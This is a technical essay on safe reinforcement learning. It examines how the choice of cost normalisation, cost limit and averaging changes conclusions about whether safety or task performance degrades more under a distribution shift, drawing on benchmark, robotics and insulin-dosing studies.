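In DSRL and Safety-Gymnasium, the return score normally lies between 0 and 1, with a few exceptions on either side. With a limit of 25 and at most one unit of cost per step, the cost score can reach 40 in an episode of 1,000 steps. One unit on a shared axis therefore covers the whole normal range of return but only 2.5% of the range of cost.

A bar chart of both scores therefore makes the change in cost look much larger than the change in return. For the invented policy under DSRL's rules, the return bar shrinks by about a sixth while the cost bar grows to two and a half times its height. Real results can be more lopsided. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an algorithm with a return score of 1.04 and a cost score of 57 on another running task. On an axis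 tall enough to show that cost, losing all of the return would shorten its bar by less than 2% of the axis height.

Liu and colleagues normalize cost differently from reward "to better distinguish the results". This works for comparing algorithms, but not for comparing a fall in return with a rise in cost.

They also use a better kind of plot to describe their datasets, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. A transfer study could draw each policy on such a plot as an arrow from its nominal result to its shifted one, and mark the cost limit with a vertical line. The axis scales would still be arbitrary, but readers could easily distinguish an increase in cost, which moves a policy right, from a loss of reward, which moves it down.

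### What the cost limit does to the score

A cost return of 15 scores 1.5 at a limit of 10, which is a violation, and 0.75 at a limit of 20, which is safe. The choice of limit therefore affects claims about transfer. Under DSRL's rules, the invented policy's return score falls by 0.15 at every limit, but the change in its cost score depends on the limit, as follows.

| Cost limit | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 80 |
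|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wet floor | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Rise | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

At a limit of 10, the policy was never safe. At limits from 20 to 40, it was safe until the floor got wet, and at 80 it stayed safe throughout. The cost score rises more than the return score falls at every limit below 200.

At a limit of 20, the policy starts exactly at the limit, and its cost score rises by 1.5, the same as its relative change of 150%. The two match whenever a policy's nominal cost equals the limit, because both are then divided by the same number. Since training tends to push cost up to the limit, the limit multiple often has the same weakness as relative change.

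Researchers use all the limits in the table. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and Keswani and colleagues both test new algorithms on DSRL's tasks, but the limits vary between papers and even within a single paper.

| Experiment | Limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks | Limit on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20, 40 and 80 | 10, 20 and 40 |
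| Su and colleagues, test with several limits | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 40 |
| Su and colleagues, test with strict limits | 10 | 5 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 10 | 5 |

Both newer papers take the cost limits of 10 and 5 from an earlier paper on an algorithm called FISOR, and neither derives them from the harm an unsafe step would do.

Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, shows how much the limit matters. It ignores the limit during training, so changing the limit affects only the score. On the running task, its cost score is 3.72 in the table of Liu and colleagues and 12.19 in that of Keswani and colleagues. The first score is an average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which is the same as dividing a fixed cost by 34.3. The raw costs are therefore about 128 and 122 unsafe steps. The cloned policy took slightly fewer unsafe steps in the newer experiment, but its cost score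 was more than three times as high.

The limit can also change whether a method counts as safe. On a task where a car drives to goals among hazards, behavior cloning has a normalized cost of 0.33 in the older table, which counts as safe, and 1.54 in the newer one, which counts as unsafe. The raw costs are about 11 and 15 unsafe steps, respectively. Both are above the newer limit of 10 and well below the older limits.

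Cost scores can move in the opposite direction from the raw cost. Su and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three limits on the running task. As the limit rose from 10 to 40, the cost score fell from 0.45 to 0.34, while the number of unsafe steps rose from 4.5 to 13.6.

Episode length also matters, because 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000 are a much smaller share than 25 out of 200. Liu and colleagues found that many algorithms failed to stay safe on Safety-Gymnasium's circle tasks, where a robot earns reward by driving in a circle, but stayed safe on nearly identical tasks from another suite. They attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps.

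The limit used for scoring can differ from the one used for training. Su and colleagues tested this with an existing algorithm, the constrained decision transformer, which imitates recorded behavior that matches a requested return and cost. They requested 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the true limit. On a task where a car drives in a circle, the cost scores were 0.61, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.90, while the return score stayed at 0.71 or 0.72. The 70% version was about four times as far below the limit as the 100% version, with almost no loss of return. If a shift raised both cost scores by 0.2, only the 100% version would exceed the limit. On one driving task, however, all four versions had cost scores of about 1.9, so requesting a lower cost does not always produce one.

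### What an average can hide

DSRL counts a policy as safe if its average cost score is at most 1. This average may cover episodes, training runs and cost limits, and averaging over any of them can hide violations.

Keswani and colleagues designed their algorithm, FOCAL, to keep the robot out of any state from which a violation is unavoidable. In training, they treat every step with a positive cost as a violation, but they judge safety by average cost so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. FOCAL's average cost is within the limit on every task they tested, though they state explicitly that the results do not show safety in every state.

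On one of these tasks, in which a car drives among many hazards and fragile objects, FOCAL has an average cost score of 0.65 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have scored about 1.9 and the other two close to zero. The policy from that run took about 19 unsafe steps per episode, when the limit was 10. A competing algorithm has a similar spread on a swimming task, with a score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 1.07. An engineer deploys only one policy, so they would want to know that one of the three exceeded the limit.

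Costs also vary between episodes within a single run, so the average cost can stay within the limit even when many episodes exceed it. Ji and colleagues partly show this variation by sorting the costs recorded during training into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". An ordinary Lagrangian algorithm and one with a steadier penalty earned similar rewards, but the steadier one's costs fell in the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often.

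Averaging cost scores over several limits can hide a violation. On a simulated driving task, the policies that Su and colleagues trained for limits of 10, 20 and 40 had cost scores of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81. The average is 0.72, which counts as safe, although the policy trained for a limit of 20 exceeded that limit. Similarly, a policy that always took 30 unsafe steps would average 0.875 over limits of 20, 40 and 80, although it exceeds the limit of 20 by 50%.

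Averages over tasks can hide violations in the same way. Su and colleagues' algorithm averages 0.73 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but scores 2.14 and 1.90 on the two in which a car drives in a circle. The older violation score in Safety Gym avoids this problem because it is zero whenever cost is within the limit. A very safe result on one task therefore can't offset a violation on another, and the average is zero only if every task is safe.

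### Duration and depth of violations

Eckel and colleagues propose a different measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. Unlike the cost return, EMCC distinguishes 25 separate one-step contacts with a hazard, which score 1, from a single stay of 25 steps in the hazard, which scores 25.

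EMCC could help explain a rise in cost after a shift. Suppose the invented policy enters hazards ten times per episode on the dry floor and stays for two steps each time, for a total of 20 unsafe steps. On the wet floor, the total of 50 could come from ten visits of five steps, which would raise EMCC from 2 to 5, or from 25 visits of two steps, which would leave it at 2. The first pattern suggests the robot has trouble getting out of hazards, perhaps because it slides, while the second suggests it has trouble avoiding them.

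The measure is best used alongside the cost return, because in the second case EMCC would show no degradation even though the robot enters hazards two and a half times as often. EMCC also depends on the simulator's time step, since halving the step doubles the number of steps in the same slide. Eckel and colleagues designed it to assess safety during training, and it has no obvious counterpart for reward, so it can't show whether cost or reward degraded more.

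Measuring severity calls for a violation-depth profile, which shows how often violations reach each depth. Depth can be how far an episode's cost exceeds the limit. If the invented policy's costs are exponentially distributed, with averages of 20 on the dry floor and 50 on the wet one, it has this profile.

| Unsafe steps above the limit of 25 | More than 0 | More than 25 | More than 75 | More than 175 |
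|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes on the dry floor | 29% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Episodes on the wet floor | 61% | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |

The wet floor roughly doubles the share of episodes that break the limit, but it makes the largest violations in the table about 400 times as frequent. If extreme episodes are the ones that destroy a robot, the increase in these violations is the most important result in the table.

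Depth can also be a physical quantity, such as how many centimetres a robot goes into a hazard or how far it exceeds a speed limit. A profile of physical depth needs no cost limit, so researchers don't have to choose between 10, 20 and 80. But they can't build one from the usual benchmark data, because an unsafe step has a cost of 1 at any depth. They would have to log positions and speeds during the test.

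## Simulator experiments with altered physics or observations

Most benchmarks test a policy in the same environment it trained in, but researchers can easily create a shift by changing one physical quantity in the simulator and leaving the reward, cost and policy unchanged. Several groups have done this with safe policies. Most of their published numbers compare algorithms after the shift rather than one policy before and after it, so we have to infer degradation from them.

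### Poles and limbs of the wrong size

Mankowitz and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2020. They knew of no previous work on whether an agent still satisfies its constraints when the model it trained on is wrong. They simulated a cart that swings a pole upright, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. A step is unsafe if the pole moves too fast near the top, one of the walker's joints turns too quickly, or one of the four-legged robot's joints bends too far. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1,000 points. The cost limits apply to the average cost per step.

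| Body | Altered quantity | Nominal value | Test values | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Damping of the cart | 0.001 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 0.115 |
| Cart and pole | Damping of the joint | 0 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 0.115 |
| Cart and pole | Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.115 |
| Walker | Length of the thigh | 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 0.1 |
| Walker | Length of the torso | 0.3 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.1 |
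| Four-legged robot | Length of the shin | 0.25 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 0.7 |

The shifts vary a lot in size. The walker's thigh is at most about a third shorter than normal, while the four-legged robot's shins are at least 3.4 times their normal length. The researchers picked the values by hand, which they describe as common practice. Any average over the tests therefore depends on how many mild and severe values they included.

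The baseline, C-D4PG, is a standard learning algorithm with a Lagrangian penalty, trained only on the default physics. It had an average return of 673 and an average overshoot of 0.18 across all the test values. Its penalized return, which subtracts 1,000 points per unit of overshoot, was 491.

A weight of 1,000 gives the same exchange rate as the range scale, so an overshoot of 0.18 counts as a loss of about 180 points, less than a fifth of the maximum return. The same overshoot looks much worse relative to the limits. Five of the six tasks have a limit of 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.18 puts the cost at more than two and a half times the limit.

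The average includes the four-legged robot, whose limit is 0.7. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, that robot's overshoot cannot exceed 0.3. The other five tasks must therefore have an average overshoot of at least about 0.16, which is still about one and a half times the limit.

### Whether return or cost degraded more

Mankowitz and colleagues plot the nominal returns but do not print the values. The averages they do print still allow a partial answer if C-D4PG met its limits under the default physics, as they report.

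Overshoot was then zero before the shift and rose by 0.18, or 182 points before rounding. Return fell from an unknown level to 673. The loss of return was larger than the rise in overshoot only if the average nominal return was above 855. The maximum is 1,000, so the average could have been above or below 855.

In relative terms, cost definitely rose more than return fell on the five tasks with low limits. Nominal cost on these tasks averaged at most 0.11. Wherever cost exceeds the limit, it equals the limit plus the overshoot, so an average overshoot of 0.16 requires an average cost of at least 0.17, even if a few very bad environments account for all the overshoot. Cost therefore rose by at least half. Return on these tasks averaged at least 600, even if the four-legged robot earned the full 1,000 points, so it fell by at most 40%.

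| Scale | Loss of return | Rise in cost | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range scale, counting only overshoot | At most 0.33 | 0.18 | Return, if it started above 855 |
| Relative change, five tasks | At most 40% | At least 50% | Cost |
| Limit multiple, five tasks | None | About 1.5 or more, counting only overshoot | No comparison |

If the average nominal return was above 855, the result reverses between the two scales that allow a comparison, as tends to happen when nominal costs are low. If it was below 855, cost degraded more than reward on both scales.

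### Exchange rates at which algorithms change places

The study's main purpose was to test training methods that anticipate a shift. For each action the agent takes, the simulator also computes where that action would have led under two altered versions of the physics. The robust methods use the worst of the three outcomes to estimate future reward (R-D4PG), future cost (RC-D4PG) or both (R3C-D4PG). A softer version, SR3C-D4PG, averages the outcomes for reward and uses the worst one for cost.

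We can use the return and the penalized return to calculate the overshoot to more decimal places than the researchers report, and then try other weights.

| Algorithm | Return | Overshoot | Penalized return, weight 100 | Weight 1,000 | Weight 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3C-D4PG | 734 | 0.099 | 725 | 635 | 437 |
| SR3C-D4PG | 723 | 0.122 | 711 | 601 | 357 |
| R-D4PG | 708 | 0.166 | 691 | 542 | 210 |
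| RC-D4PG | 684 | 0.106 | 674 | 579 | 367 |
| C-D4PG | 673 | 0.182 | 655 | 491 | 128 |

R-D4PG earns 23.5 points more than RC-D4PG, but its overshoot is 0.060 higher. The two score equally when overshoot is given a weight of 23.5/0.060, or about 391 with unrounded figures, and RC-D4PG ranks higher at any larger weight. In the same experiment with a second learning algorithm, DMPO, the corresponding pair scores equally at a weight of about 178. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, these weights equal 0.39 and 0.18 points of return per unsafe step. The cost-robust version therefore ranks higher in both cases for anyone who considers an unsafe step at least half as bad as losing a point of return.

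SR3C-D4PG and RC-D4PG swap ranks at a weight of about 2,370, so the published order of the five algorithms holds only for weights between 391 and 2,370. Some benchmarks divide return by its range and cost by a limit of 0.1, which implies a weight of 10,000 and would rank RC-D4PG second instead of third. R3C-D4PG ranks first at any weight because it has the highest return and the lowest overshoot, and C-D4PG ranks last because it has the lowest return and the highest overshoot.

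These crossing points are rough. The returns of R-D4PG and RC-D4PG differ by only 23.5 points, and their reported spreads are 65 and 84 points, so repeating the experiment could easily move the crossing or remove it.

These reversals are also between the algorithms' results after the shift, and they don't show how much each algorithm degraded, because every number in the table comes from the shifted environments. Suppose R-D4PG's return fell from 850 to 708 and RC-D4PG's from 700 to 684. RC-D4PG would have the lower return after the shift because it traded reward for caution during training, but it would have lost far less. The table is equally consistent with RC-D4PG having lost more.

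### Scores relative to a baseline that also shifted

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) used the same family of simulated bodies to train policies on five tasks, with a limit of 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They then changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the walker's torso length by up to two thirds, or the four-legged robot's torso density by up to half.

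The number of unsafe steps depends on the simulator's safety coefficient, which sets how far a joint or a cart can go before a step counts as unsafe. For each task, Queeney and Benosman looked for the strictest setting, among those they tried, at which a standard safe algorithm could still earn as much reward as one that ignored cost. Mankowitz and colleagues used 0.3 for every task, the most lenient setting that Queeney and Benosman tried. Both studies restrict joint angles when the four-legged robot walks, but Mankowitz and colleagues allow 700 unsafe steps per episode, while Queeney and Benosman use a stricter definition of unsafe and allow 100.

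Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU, collects data only from the default simulator. For each recorded movement, it generates five variants in which every coordinate changes by more or less than it did in the recording, by about 10% on average. It then estimates future reward and cost from the five variants, giving worse outcomes more weight. With their settings, the worst of the five gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%. A risk-neutral version weights all five equally.

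*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with a more pessimistic method. It trains two extra networks, one for reward and one for cost, to find the most harmful small changes, with an average size of 2%, instead of sampling variants at random. As in RAMU, the changes are made only in the calculations, so the robot never encounters them during training.

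The table combines results from the two papers. "Safe" is the share of policies and test environments in which average cost met the limit.

| Method | Safe | Normalized reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, risk-neutral | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong quantity | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
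| Adversarial training, 5% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial training, 10% | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

Domain randomization trains on many simulators with different physics. The better version varies the same quantity as the tests, while the "wrong quantity" version varies something else, such as friction. Adversarial training lets an opponent choose the robot's action on 5% or 10% of training steps, and the opponent always aims to raise the robot's cost.

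Two pairs of methods rank differently depending on whether we measure safety by the share of safe cases or by normalized cost. Domain randomization is safe slightly more often than risk-neutral RAMU (76% against 74%) but has a higher normalized cost (0.72 against 0.67). Randomizing the wrong quantity is likewise safe more often than standard safe RL but has a higher cost. The rankings can differ because the share of safe cases doesn't reflect how far a policy is from the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 unsafe steps. A policy with 90, 90, 90 and 300 unsafe steps in four environments is safe in three of them, while one with 105, 105, 60 and 60 is safe in only two, even though it has fewer unsafe steps overall (330 against 570). The published gaps are small, so I would not draw strong conclusions from either pair.

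A bigger problem for our purposes is that the normalization hides how standard safe RL's own performance changes across test environments. Queeney and Benosman divide each method's reward and cost by those of standard safe RL in the same environment, so standard safe RL scores 1.00 everywhere, however badly it did. Another method's scores show only how it compares with standard safe RL in that environment.

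| | Normal torso | Long torso |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe RL, return | 900 | 500 |
| Other method, return | 850 | 550 |
| Normalized reward of other method | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Standard safe RL, unsafe steps | 90 | 300 |
| Other method, unsafe steps | 60 | 150 |
| Normalized cost of other method | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On the long torso, the other method loses 300 points and takes two and a half times as many unsafe steps, yet both of its normalized scores improve. The same thing happened with the invented policy when we divided its results by those of an agent trained on the wet floor. The normalized scores show which method performs better on the altered robot, but not that both methods got worse.

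Something like the invented pattern occurred for return. Queeney and colleagues report that their method earned less than standard safe RL in the nominal environment in most cases, but 6% more on average across the test environments. Any increasing rescaling of return preserves such a switch in order, so where one occurs, standard safe RL must have lost more return than the robust method. The normalized score of 1.00 doesn't show that loss.

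The share of safe cases is the only column that partly reflects the baseline's degradation, because it compares raw cost with a fixed limit. Standard safe RL exceeded that limit in about half of the cases. Reward has no equivalent column because nobody set a minimum return, so these papers' summaries would not show failures at the task itself, such as walkers falling over.

For choosing between methods, the follow-up's results are fairly clear. Optimal transport perturbations were safe in 87% of cases against 80% for RAMU, and had a third less cost. Both differences are statistically significant, while the small difference in reward is not. Adversarial training at 10% is harder to rank against the new method, because it has a lower cost (0.28 against 0.34) and a lower reward (0.95 against 1.06). It wins only if the baseline's entire cost is worth more than about 1.8 times the baseline's entire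 reward. We can't convert this into points per unsafe step, because the baseline's reward and cost differ from one environment to the next. (As and colleagues later tested SPiDR on similar tasks, in the same paper as their robot trials.)

### Altered observations

These experiments all changed the robot's body or surroundings. Liu and colleagues, who called late arrival and collision incomparable losses in their 2022 study, instead gave trained agents false observations of an unchanged world in the same study. They designed one attack to raise the agent's cost as much as possible and another to raise its reward.

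Liu and colleagues found that the second attack causes unsafe behavior while the reward holds up, which makes it hard to detect for an operator who watches only the return. If the return doesn't fall at all, cost worsened and reward did not, so cost degraded more on every increasing scale.

For a perfectly trained agent, the result follows from the definition of the problem. An agent that acts on false observations still follows some policy in the original environment, though not the intended one. The intended policy has the highest return of any policy that meets the limit, so if an attack raises the return, the resulting policy must break the limit.

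With the cautious and reckless policies from earlier, the best return under a limit of 25 unsafe steps was 720, and each extra unsafe step added at most 2 points. An attack that raises the return to 800 must therefore exceed the limit by at least 40 steps, for a total of at least 65. This argument doesn't carry over to altered physics, which may change the highest return possible within the limit. For example, a robot whose wheels grip better can sometimes be both faster and safer.

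This is the clearest example so far of safety degrading while competence does not. But it is weak evidence about ordinary shifts, because the attacker searched specifically for errors that keep reward high. A different attacker could search for errors that make a robot stand still, and then return would collapse while cost fell to zero. Liu and colleagues found that attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning don't always work against safe agents. Dirt on a camera lens isn't selected for its effect on reward or cost, and it may well reduce return and raise cost together.

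### Agents that adapt during the test

More recent experiments let the agent adapt after the shift. In-context reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many tasks and then freezes it. On a new task, the network receives a record of its own earlier episodes as input, and its behavior can improve as the record grows. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) added a cost limit to this setting and proposed a training method called SCARED.

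Some of the tests involve a large shift from the training conditions. In a grid world called DarkRoom, the agent starts in the center, observes only its own position, and has to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. Goals and obstacles cluster near the center during training and near the edges in the tests. The shift is milder in other tests, where a simulated cheetah or ant has to run without exceeding a hidden speed limit drawn from the same range as in training.

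With such agents, the return and cost after the shift depend on how many test episodes are run. Moeini and colleagues report that an older method, Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), lost return and incurred more cost over successive test episodes with the ant, so a longer test makes it look worse. SCARED improved on both over the same number of episodes.

The choice of episodes can also favor return over cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* measures return over the last three episodes and cost over all of them. This is reasonable because a collision does harm whenever it happens, while a clumsy first attempt at a task may not matter. But if we compared degradations this way, cost would include the agent's early exploration and return would not. For the cheetah, the return of a new version of Safe AD was 207 over the last three episodes and 243 over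 all ten.

Whether an agent meets the constraint also depends on the period over which cost is measured. Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost of each test episode to be within the limit. A follow-up paper, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), requires only the average over the episodes to be within it. Under a limit of 5, an agent with a cost of 10 in its first episode and 2 in each of the next nine fails the first requirement but meets the second, because its average cost is 2.8.

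Violation counts and severity can rank methods differently here too. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares three methods on the ant with unseen speed limits. A-Lag adds a penalty for predicted cost to Safe AD and raises that penalty after every episode that exceeds its limit. CDT is the constrained decision transformer. The last column is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

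| Method | Return | Episodes over the limit | Average excess cost | Excess per violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 351 | 35.6% | 2.2 | 6 |
| A-Lag | 286 | 18.4% | 2.2 | 12 |
| CDT | 387 | 36.4% | 40.5 | 111 |

A-Lag breaks the cost limit about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so their excess costs are about the same. CDT breaks the limit about as often as Safe AD, but its excess cost is 18 times as high. If we subtract weighted excess cost from return, Safe AD scores higher than A-Lag at any weight that seems reasonable, because its return is 64 points higher. CDT scores higher than Safe AD only if each unit of excess cost counts for less than about 0.94 points of return.

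For the cheetah, the disagreement goes the other way. A-Lag breaks the limit more often than Safe AD (15.8% of episodes against 12.3%), but it exceeds the limit by about 13 each time, compared with 20 for Safe AD, so its excess cost is lower.

An agent can also incur low cost because it performs the task badly. In DarkRoom, CDT broke its limit in 10.8% of episodes, less often than the other two methods, but it almost never found the goal. A shift that stops an agent from pursuing its goal can keep it away from hazards too, and this would look like successful transfer in a study that reported only violations.

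The 2026 follow-up to SCARED adds a shield that uses a learned model to predict the future cost of each possible action before the agent acts. The shield makes an action less likely if its predicted cost exceeds what remains of the cost limit. The limits used in testing were spread evenly from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5. For the ant, the shield raised average return from 248 to 324 and lowered average cost from 1.34 to 0.34, so the shielded agent is better at any exchange rate between return and cost. For the cheetah, it lowered return from 253 to 154 and cost from 1.84 to 0.35, so the shielded agent is better only if one unit of cost counts for more than about 66 units of return.

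| Scale | Return given up | Cost avoided | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 39% | 81% | Cost |
| Log change | 0.49 | 1.66 | Cost |
| Unshielded return and average limit | 0.39 | 0.60 | Cost |
| Points, and overshoot of the average limit | 98 | 0 | Return |

The last row differs because both average costs are already below the average limit, so lowering cost further doesn't count. This slightly understates the shield's benefit, since some tests had limits close to zero. If each agent's cost were the same at every limit, the shield would reduce average overshoot from 0.34 to 0.01. The trade would then be worthwhile if we valued avoiding a unit of overshoot at more than about 300 points, compared with 66 points if we count all cost. These numbers again compare two agents on the same test tasks, so to measure degradation we would also need each agent's return and cost on its training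 tasks.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues suggest a reason for the cheetah's low return. Their model's predictions were less accurate for the cheetah than for any other body, which may have made the shield too pessimistic and led it to reject useful actions. If they are right, the agent's design partly determines whether a shift lowers return or raises cost, because the same prediction error could raise cost for an agent with a more optimistic shield.

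## Tests on unseen patients and unseen game levels

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues comes closer to measuring degradation directly, because it reports results for the same policies before and after the shift, which here is a change of patient. For the altered poles and limbs, we had to work around missing nominal values.

### A controller trained on one patient

Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it. In a person with diabetes, too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can push it dangerously low. The study's simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the agent receives a noisy glucose reading, along with information such as the insulin still active and the time of the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin,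 some food, both or neither. It can't observe how strongly a patient responds to insulin or how fast they absorb food, both of which vary between patients.

Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They used each algorithm to train a separate policy for each of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age group. They trained each policy only on patient 1 in its group, then tested it without retraining on patients 2 to 10.

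They report two clinical measures. Time in Range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The Risk Index is the average over the whole test of

10 f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

and G is the glucose level in mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and grows in both directions. It is about 7.7 at both ends of the target range, about 22 at 50 and at 250, and 100 at 20 and at 600.

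| Algorithm | Time in Range (%), training patients | Time in Range (%), unseen patients | Risk Index, training patients | Risk Index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 ± 2.22 | 76.73 ± 3.98 | 4.09 ± 0.65 | 5.72 ± 1.02 |
| CUP | 89.36 ± 3.12 | 77.70 ± 4.90 | 3.27 ± 0.79 | 5.88 ± 1.42 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 ± 0.44 | 75.42 ± 0.38 | 3.50 ± 0.14 | 6.27 ± 0.20 |
| CRPO | 84.94 ± 4.26 | 74.50 ± 2.27 | 4.12 ± 0.76 | 6.14 ± 0.53 |
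| PPOLag | 85.29 ± 4.06 | 75.20 ± 2.63 | 4.07 ± 0.95 | 6.23 ± 0.58 |
| RCPO | 82.98 ± 6.12 | 74.09 ± 2.77 | 4.70 ± 1.51 | 6.40 ± 0.62 |
| TRPOLag | 82.79 ± 4.65 | 74.43 ± 2.38 | 4.80 ± 0.88 | 6.60 ± 0.39 |
| PCPO | 36.74 ± 1.84 | 38.75 ± 0.52 | 20.34 ± 0.33 | 19.97 ± 0.33 |

The paper gives two examples of safety limits, a Time in Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO meets both limits on the training patients but misses both on the unseen ones.

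### Recomputing the table

For CPO, whether range control or risk seems to have degraded more depends on whether we report time in range or time out of range. Time in Range fell by 12%, a smaller change than the 40% rise in the Risk Index, but the time that patients spent out of range rose by 83%, from 12.72% to 23.27%. This is the complement problem again, and it affects all seven algorithms that met the limits in training.

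| Algorithm | Fall in Time in Range | Rise in Risk Index | Rise in time out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12% | 40% | 83% |
| CUP | 13% | 80% | 110% |
| FOCOPS | 14% | 79% | 106% |
| CRPO | 12% | 49% | 69% |
| PPOLag | 12% | 53% | 69% |
| RCPO | 11% | 36% | 52% |
| TRPOLag | 10% | 37% | 49% |

The rise in the Risk Index lies between the other two percentages in every row. One could therefore use the same measurements to argue that risk degraded more, or that it degraded less, for all seven algorithms, by choosing which of the two percentages to compare it with.

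In their ICML 2026 slides, Kwon and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in Time in Range of more than 10%. Time in Range is itself a percentage, so this could mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. The claim is true of all seven algorithms if it means a relative change, but of only five if it means percentage points.

The range scale avoids the complement problem. Time in Range runs from 0 to 100, and so does the Risk Index for glucose levels between 20 and 600. On that scale, Time in Range fell by 8 to 13 points and the Risk Index rose by 2 to 3 points, so Time in Range worsened more for all seven.

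The next table uses two more scales, headroom and nominal deviations. Headroom uses the example limits as the acceptable levels, and nominal deviations use the ± values for the training patients as the divisors.

| Algorithm | Headroom used, Time in Range | Headroom used, Risk Index | Deviations, Time in Range | Deviations, Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| CUP | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
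| FOCOPS | 1.6 | 1.8 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| CRPO | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| PPOLag | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| RCPO | 3.0 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| TRPOLag | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Risk used up more of its headroom for all seven algorithms. RCPO and TRPOLag had the largest ratios, mainly because their Risk Indexes started only 0.3 and 0.2 below the limit.

This agreement depends on where the limits are set. If the limit for the Risk Index were 5.5 instead of 5, Time in Range would have used up more of its headroom than the Risk Index for all seven algorithms. If the minimum Time in Range were 70% instead of 80%, only PCPO would have missed it on the unseen patients. The paper offers 80% and 5 only as examples, so they can't support a conclusion that changes when the Risk Index limit is raised by half a point.

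In nominal deviations, Time in Range degraded more than the Risk Index for five algorithms, and the Risk Index degraded more for two, CRPO and TRPOLag. The interpretation depends on the ± values, which the table's caption doesn't define. According to the appendix, all results are averages over three training runs, and the ± values in a later test there are standard deviations across three runs. Those in the main table are probably the same, in which case they measure how much training runs differ from one another, not how much a patient's glucose control varies between episodes.

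A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. Even if the runs follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation stretches from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. FOCOPS's loss in Time in Range comes to 28.8 standard deviations because its three runs happened to agree closely, although its raw loss was not much larger than the others'. Most of the differences in the last two columns are far too small to be reliable given this uncertainty.

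The appendix also lists results on unseen patients separately for each type of diabetes, and their averages don't quite match the main table. For CPO, the averages are a Time in Range of 80.0% and a Risk Index of 5.2, compared with 76.7% and 5.7 in the main table. Recalculating with the appendix figures makes most of the gaps smaller but doesn't change any ordering in the two tables above.

### Two measures of one glucose trace

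Kwon and colleagues present both Time in Range and the Risk Index as safety outcomes, and they calculate both from the same record of glucose levels. Their table therefore shows that safety got worse on unseen patients, but it doesn't compare safety with anything else. The appendix offers some support for treating Time in Range as competence and only the Risk Index as safety, since policies with higher reward had a higher Time in Range and policies with lower cost had a lower Risk Index.

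The two measures still capture different things. A patient whose glucose stayed at 175 mg/dL all week would have a perfect Time in Range and a Risk Index of 6.8, which is over the example limit. One measure can even improve while the other worsens. In one test, the researchers gave the trained policies a filter with fixed rules, such as stopping insulin when glucose was low and falling. For CPO and type 1 diabetes, the filter raised Time in Range from 81.7% to 82.7% but also raised the Risk Index from 4.8 to 6.0. It made episodes of low glucose rarer and episodes of high glucose more common.

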